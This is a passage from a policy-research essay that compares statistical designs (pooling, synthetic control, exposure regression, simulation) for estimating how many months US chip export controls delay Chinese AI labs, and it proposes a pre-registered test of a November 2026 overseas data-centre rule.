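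Pooling labs shortens the wait. If the intervals vary by only two months, four labs can supply the 16 intervals needed before the rule in two years, and the 16 needed after it in under three. These figures assume that the labs' intervals vary independently. They probably don't, since several Chinese labs changed their plans at once when OpenAI released o1. If the correlation between labs is *ρ*, pooling *m* labs raises the number of intervals needed by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. With four labs and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 1.9, so the study needs 30 intervals on each side of the rule, and those before it take nearly four years to accumulate. With seven labs it needs 45, which still takes more than three years. However many labs are pooled, each must supply at least 16*ρ* intervals, or about five at this correlation.

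Pooling also assumes that the rule delays every lab by about the same amount. If it delays one lab in four by two months and the others not at all, the average delay is half a month, which takes sixteen times as many intervals to detect as a two-month delay at every lab. Adding Chinese labs to the pool does not remove the effect of a shock that reaches every lab in the same month as the rule, as ChatGPT nearly did.

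### A synthetic control

Economists often use a synthetic control when a policy affects a single country or company. They build a stand-in from a weighted mix of unaffected ones, with weights that make the mix follow the affected one as closely as possible before the policy. For a Chinese lab, one would choose weights *w*, none of them negative and together adding up to 1, that minimise

Σ (*Y*(t) − Σ *w*(j) × *Y*(j,t))²

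over the months *t* before the rule. *Y*(t) is the Chinese lab's capability score and *Y*(j,t) is that of comparison lab *j*. After the rule, the estimated effect is the gap between the lab and its stand-in.

Suppose a Chinese lab scores 120, 126 and 132 at six-month intervals before an export rule. Over the same period, one foreign lab scores 116, 120 and 124 and another scores 124, 132 and 140, so their average matches the Chinese lab's score each time. Six months after the rule, the foreign labs score 130 and 152, an average of 141. If the Chinese lab scores 138, it is three points behind. The foreign average rose nine points in those six months, so a three-point gap equals a delay of two months.

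A synthetic control needs scores for every lab, on the same index, over a long period before the rule being studied. Epoch AI has such scores from January 2023, which is too late for the October 2022 rules but would give about two years of data before the H20 restriction of April 2025. Chinese labs were already under the earlier rules during those two years, so the method could only estimate what the H20 restriction added.

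Few labs are suitable for comparison, either. Mistral, in France, can buy any Nvidia chip it can afford, but it has been weaker than the best Chinese labs. Its Medium 3 model of May 2025 scored about 135 on Epoch's index, against about 142 for the version of DeepSeek's R1 released that month and 147 for OpenAI's o3. A mix of 58% OpenAI and 42% Mistral would match DeepSeek's score. But Epoch's uncertainty range for the Mistral model runs from about 125 to 136, so OpenAI's weight could be anywhere from about half to more than three-quarters. The mix would then consist mostly of a company with nearly ninety times DeepSeek's chips, so it would be a poor estimate of how DeepSeek would have done without export controls.

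The usual check on a synthetic control is to repeat the exercise for each comparison lab, as if the rule had applied to that lab instead. If the Chinese lab's gap is the largest, that counts as evidence of an effect. But with five comparison labs, the Chinese lab would have the largest of the six gaps one time in six by chance. A result at the 5% level requires at least 19 comparison labs, far more than the number of labs outside China that train models near the frontier. Liu and colleagues used a related method, synthetic difference-in-differences, to check their results for the 2007 rule, but they had data on thousands of firms.

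### Comparing labs by their dependence on the restricted source

A rule that closes one source of chips should do most harm to the labs that depended on it most. This design compares Chinese labs with each other, so it needs no foreign comparison group. In its regression form,

*y*(i,t) = *α*(i) + *λ*(t) + *β* × Exposure(i) × Post(t) + *ε*(i,t),

Exposure is the share of lab *i*'s training compute that came from the restricted source before the rule. *α*(i) is the lab's usual level, and *λ*(t) captures changes that affected all Chinese labs in period *t*. For example, if an American company releases a model early and every Chinese lab's capability lag grows by a month, *λ*(t) accounts for that month.

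Suppose one lab rented 80% of its training compute abroad and another rented 20%. After a rule restricts these rentals, the time between releases grows from six months to ten at the first lab and from six to seven at the second. The first lab's increase is three months larger and its rented share is 60 percentage points higher, a difference of half a month for every ten points. If the rule would not have delayed a lab that rented no chips, it delayed the first lab by four months and the second by one.

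That last assumption is the weak one. If the rule also set off a scramble for Chinese chips that delayed every lab by another two months, the intervals would be twelve and nine months. The regression would still give half a month for every ten points, because *λ*(t) would absorb the two-month delay shared by all the labs.

There are already signs of a scramble for domestic chips. AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), a Reuters story with four unnamed sources, reports that all three companies were redirecting part of their 2027 Nvidia spending. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan and was considering moving up to half its budget. The sources also said Chinese chipmakers could not keep up with demand. DeepSeek plans to train V5 on Ascend chips, and those bought by Tencent or ByteDance won't be available to it.

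Labs are also connected through domestic cloud services. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* found that Chinese start-ups rent compute from the clouds of companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance. If Alibaba loses capacity in Malaysia and takes back chips it was renting out in China, start-ups that never rented compute abroad lose capacity too.

Exposure to the controls is hard to measure because no lab publishes where it trains. Bloomberg reported in November 2026 that Moonshot, the lab best known for relying on overseas chips, had signed a deal for 32 servers in China containing banned Nvidia B300 chips. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) reports that Moonshot disputes the documents. At eight chips per server, the deal covers 256 chips, too few to change how a study would classify Moonshot. A larger hidden supply would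 lead a study to classify a well-supplied lab as heavily exposed and underestimate the effect of the controls.

### Simulating a lab with more chips

A simulation has no comparison group at all. One estimates how much compute a lab or country had, assumes how much it would have had without the controls, and converts the difference into capability and then into months. It is the only one of the four designs that can estimate the combined effect of all the rules on all Chinese labs. The conversion can be as simple as

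setback in months = 12 × ln(*R*) / ln(4.2) × *k*,

where *R* is compute without the controls divided by actual compute, and 4.2 is the yearly growth of frontier training runs. The factor *k* is how many months of capability a lab loses for each month of compute. At the start of 2025, Chinese models trailed by about 24 months in training compute and seven in capability, which suggests a *k* of about 0.29.

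The national chip counts for 2024 and 2026 show how wide the answers run.

| Chips China would have bought without controls | Chips China got, in H100-equivalents | *R* | Setback in compute | Setback in capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 in 2024 | 611,000 (highest estimate) | 0.8 | None | None |
| 500,000 in 2024 | 366,000 (best estimate) | 1.4 | 3 months | 1 month |
| 500,000 in 2024 | 236,000 (lowest estimate) | 2.1 | 6 months | 2 months |
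| 1 million in 2026 | 680,000 | 1.5 | 3 months | 1 month |
| 3 million in 2026 | 680,000 | 4.4 | 12 months | 4 months |

None of the rows includes chips that Chinese labs rented abroad, and the 2026 figures also leave out smuggled chips. The table treats one year's supply as the whole stock and the country as a single lab. Better counts would narrow the range. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* introduces two independent estimates, one that adds up chips from every source and one that works backwards from what the country's models need. But even a perfect count of actual chips would not show how many China would have bought without the controls.

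Capability depends less closely on compute than the formula implies. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 3, nearly ninety times the 4 × 10²⁴ that DeepSeek used to train R1. The models came out within a month of each other, and both score about 139 on Epoch's index. The formula would put DeepSeek three years behind with *k* = 1 and almost eleven months behind with *k* = 0.29. This is an extreme case, because R1 reasons at length before it answers, which helps on many of the tests. Still, an error this large means the simulation's estimate for any single lab should not carry much weight, though it might be more accurate for a country's average.

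The value of *k* also depends on the conditions in which it was measured. Chinese labs lost only 0.29 months of capability per month of compute in a period when they could distil American models, copy published methods and rent chips abroad. If any of those routes closes, *k* rises, and a simulation that uses the old value will underestimate the loss.

### A test of the November 2026 rule

The rule on overseas data centres is well suited to comparing labs by their exposure to it, because Chinese labs varied widely in how much computing capacity they rented abroad. The test is worth little unless analysts fix the labs, outcomes and dates before seeing any results. Otherwise, they can choose the definition of a major release that gives the answer they prefer.

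Techzine's *Chinese tech companies train AI models in foreign data centers*, which relays a Financial Times report, names Alibaba and ByteDance among the companies training in Southeast Asia and dates the increase in such training to April 2025, when the US restricted the H20. Moonshot relied on overseas chips for K3, and Tencent gave up prepaid contracts when the rule appeared. By contrast, Meituan trained its largest model on Chinese chips, and DeepSeek has its own stock of Nvidia chips and is moving to Huawei. Z.ai, which has partly switched to a data centre with Chinese chips, falls in between because an insider still expected the rule to delay GLM-5.5. MiniMax should be left out of the comparison unless good evidence of where it trains appears before the deadline.

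Distillation is the most serious confounder, because American labs tightened their safeguards against it in the same months. Comparing companies that the US government named in its September 2026 advisory on distillation with those it did not name gives a rough way to separate the effects of these safeguards from those of export controls.

| | Named in the distillation advisory | Not named |
|---|---|---|
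| Relied heavily on overseas chips | Moonshot, Alibaba | ByteDance, Tencent |
| Relied on them less | Z.ai, DeepSeek | Meituan |

If the compute rule matters more, ByteDance and Tencent should lose ground and Z.ai and DeepSeek should not. If the safeguards matter more, the reverse should happen. This comparison separates the two effects imperfectly, because a company that the advisory did not name may still have distilled American models.

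The periods being compared need gaps between them. Chinese companies were already rushing for chips by 12 November 2026, so the baseline should be the year ending 11 November 2026. CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes guidance of 31 May that may have affected even that baseline. It clarified whether Chinese firms' foreign subsidiaries needed licences, which may have made some of them more careful.

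Existing operators have until 17 February 2027 to get licences, but the effects may start earlier. Nvidia told partners in Southeast Asia that it was temporarily suspending shipments, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026). Models released in the spring of 2027 will mostly have finished their main training runs before the deadline. The main comparison should therefore use the half-year from 18 August 2027 to 17 February 2028 and leave out the nine months before it.

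Three outcomes are worth choosing now. The main one should be capability lag, measured on Epoch's index and averaged over every day of each period, because it reflects both late models and weak ones. Someone would have to run the tests on any of the seven labs' models that Epoch does not cover. The second is the compute used in each lab's largest training run, which is less noisy than its release dates. In 2025, Epoch's estimates for leading open models from DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot and Alibaba all fell between 3.6 and 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, though it guesses that Alibaba's proprietary Qwen3-Max took about three times as much. The third is the date of Moonshot's next wholly new model, because Moonshot relied heavily on overseas chips and insiders have forecast how long losing those chips would delay the model.

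| Outcome | Would count for an effect | Would count against a large effect |
|---|---|---|
| Average capability lag | Grows more at each of Moonshot, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent than at any of Z.ai, DeepSeek and Meituan | Grows less than a month more, on average, at the four exposed labs than at the other three |
| Largest training run, compared with the lab's largest before the rule | Stays about the same size at three or more of the exposed labs while it grows at the others | Roughly triples within a year at three or more of the exposed labs, in line with the earlier Chinese trend |
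| Kimi K4, if it is wholly new | Appears after July 2027 | Appears by March 2027 with at least twice K3's training compute |

The condition for capability lag is strict because there are so few labs. There are 35 ways to choose four labs out of seven, so if the rule made no difference and every ranking were equally likely, the four exposed labs would have the four largest increases by luck about 3% of the time. If just one of the other three labs outranks just one of them, the chance of a result at least that favourable rises to nearly 6%, above the usual 5% threshold. The July 2027 date for K4 allows the same twelve months that separated K2 and K3, Moonshot's last two wholly new models.

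Labs should stay in their original groups whatever they do later. If Moonshot moves its training to Europe, or the Commerce Department licenses its Malaysian supplier, that is part of the rule's effect in practice. The test would then estimate the effect of the rule as the government enforced it, which may be much smaller than the effect of losing the chips. ByteDance may not belong in the exposed group because the rule exempts recommender systems, so it might keep its foreign chips for those and free others for language models. Without ByteDance, there are 20 ways to choose three labs out of six, so the smallest possible p-value is exactly 5%.

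The first step, before looking at any model, is to check whether the exposed labs lost chips. Early signs suggest they did. Moonshot cancelled its Indonesian contract, and Asian data centres approached American clients to replace Chinese ones. The price of renting a B300 fell 7% between the end of October and late November 2026, according to an index cited by The Business Times. Garcia Herrero (2026) judges in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* that the threshold is low enough to cover almost any AI data centre. But if licences prove easy to get, a finding of no delay would be weak evidence about what happens when labs do lose their chips.

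*Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026) reported that Alibaba launched its flagship Qwen4-Max in the week the rule came out, which makes that week an awkward baseline for Alibaba's lag. The lag will start low and grow for months until Alibaba's next model, with or without the rule. Averaging the lag over half a year reduces this problem but does not remove it.

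### Published estimates of the delay

There are few published estimates of how many months the controls have delayed Chinese models or will delay them. None of the figures below comes from a before-and-after comparison, a synthetic control or a comparison of labs by their exposure to the controls.

| Figure | What it measures | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months or more, for Moonshot's next major model | A forecast delay if Moonshot loses all overseas compute | Unnamed people's expectations, in The Business Times |
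| Up to 3 months or more, for GLM-5.5 | A forecast delay beyond the end of 2026 | One unnamed person, in the same story |
| About 3 months, for DeepSeek's R2 | The time from its reported May 2025 date to V3.1 | Release dates; three unnamed people for the cause |
| 2 to 3 years | How much sooner China would gain a given amount of compute if it could buy three million H200s | McGuire's arithmetic from projected chip production |
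| About 2 years, or 18 months | The lag in training compute at the start of 2025 | Epoch AI's trend lines |
| Up to 9 months | A possible future capability lag | Ahmed |

The two forecasts in the first rows are judgements by people who may know their companies' plans well, but the story gives no calculation behind them. For Moonshot, a possible calculation is that if a lab does half its training on overseas chips and loses them all, a run of the same size takes twice as long, so an interval that consists mostly of training would roughly double. That matches the forecast, but the forecast could also be a round number that someone offered in conversation without calculating it.

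The R2 figure combines a real difference between dates with a judgement about its cause, a failed attempt to train on Huawei chips. The controls may have prompted that attempt only indirectly. McGuire's figure comes from an explicit calculation and would be a reasonable input for a simulation, but it describes chips. With the *k* of 0.29, two to three years of compute would become seven to eleven months of capability. That conversion is a large extrapolation from an early 2025 ratio.

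Every estimate of how far Chinese models trail, such as Epoch's lags and Ahmed's nine months, includes any gap that a later start and less money would have caused even without the controls.

Alan Estevez said in 2024 that the controls had hindered Chinese AI, and in 2026 Tencent's Dowson Tong blamed a lack of compute, but neither gave the slowdown in months. Tencent could probably estimate it better than any outsider, because it knows how long its training jobs waited for chips and which models it cancelled, though it has no obvious reason to publish an estimate.
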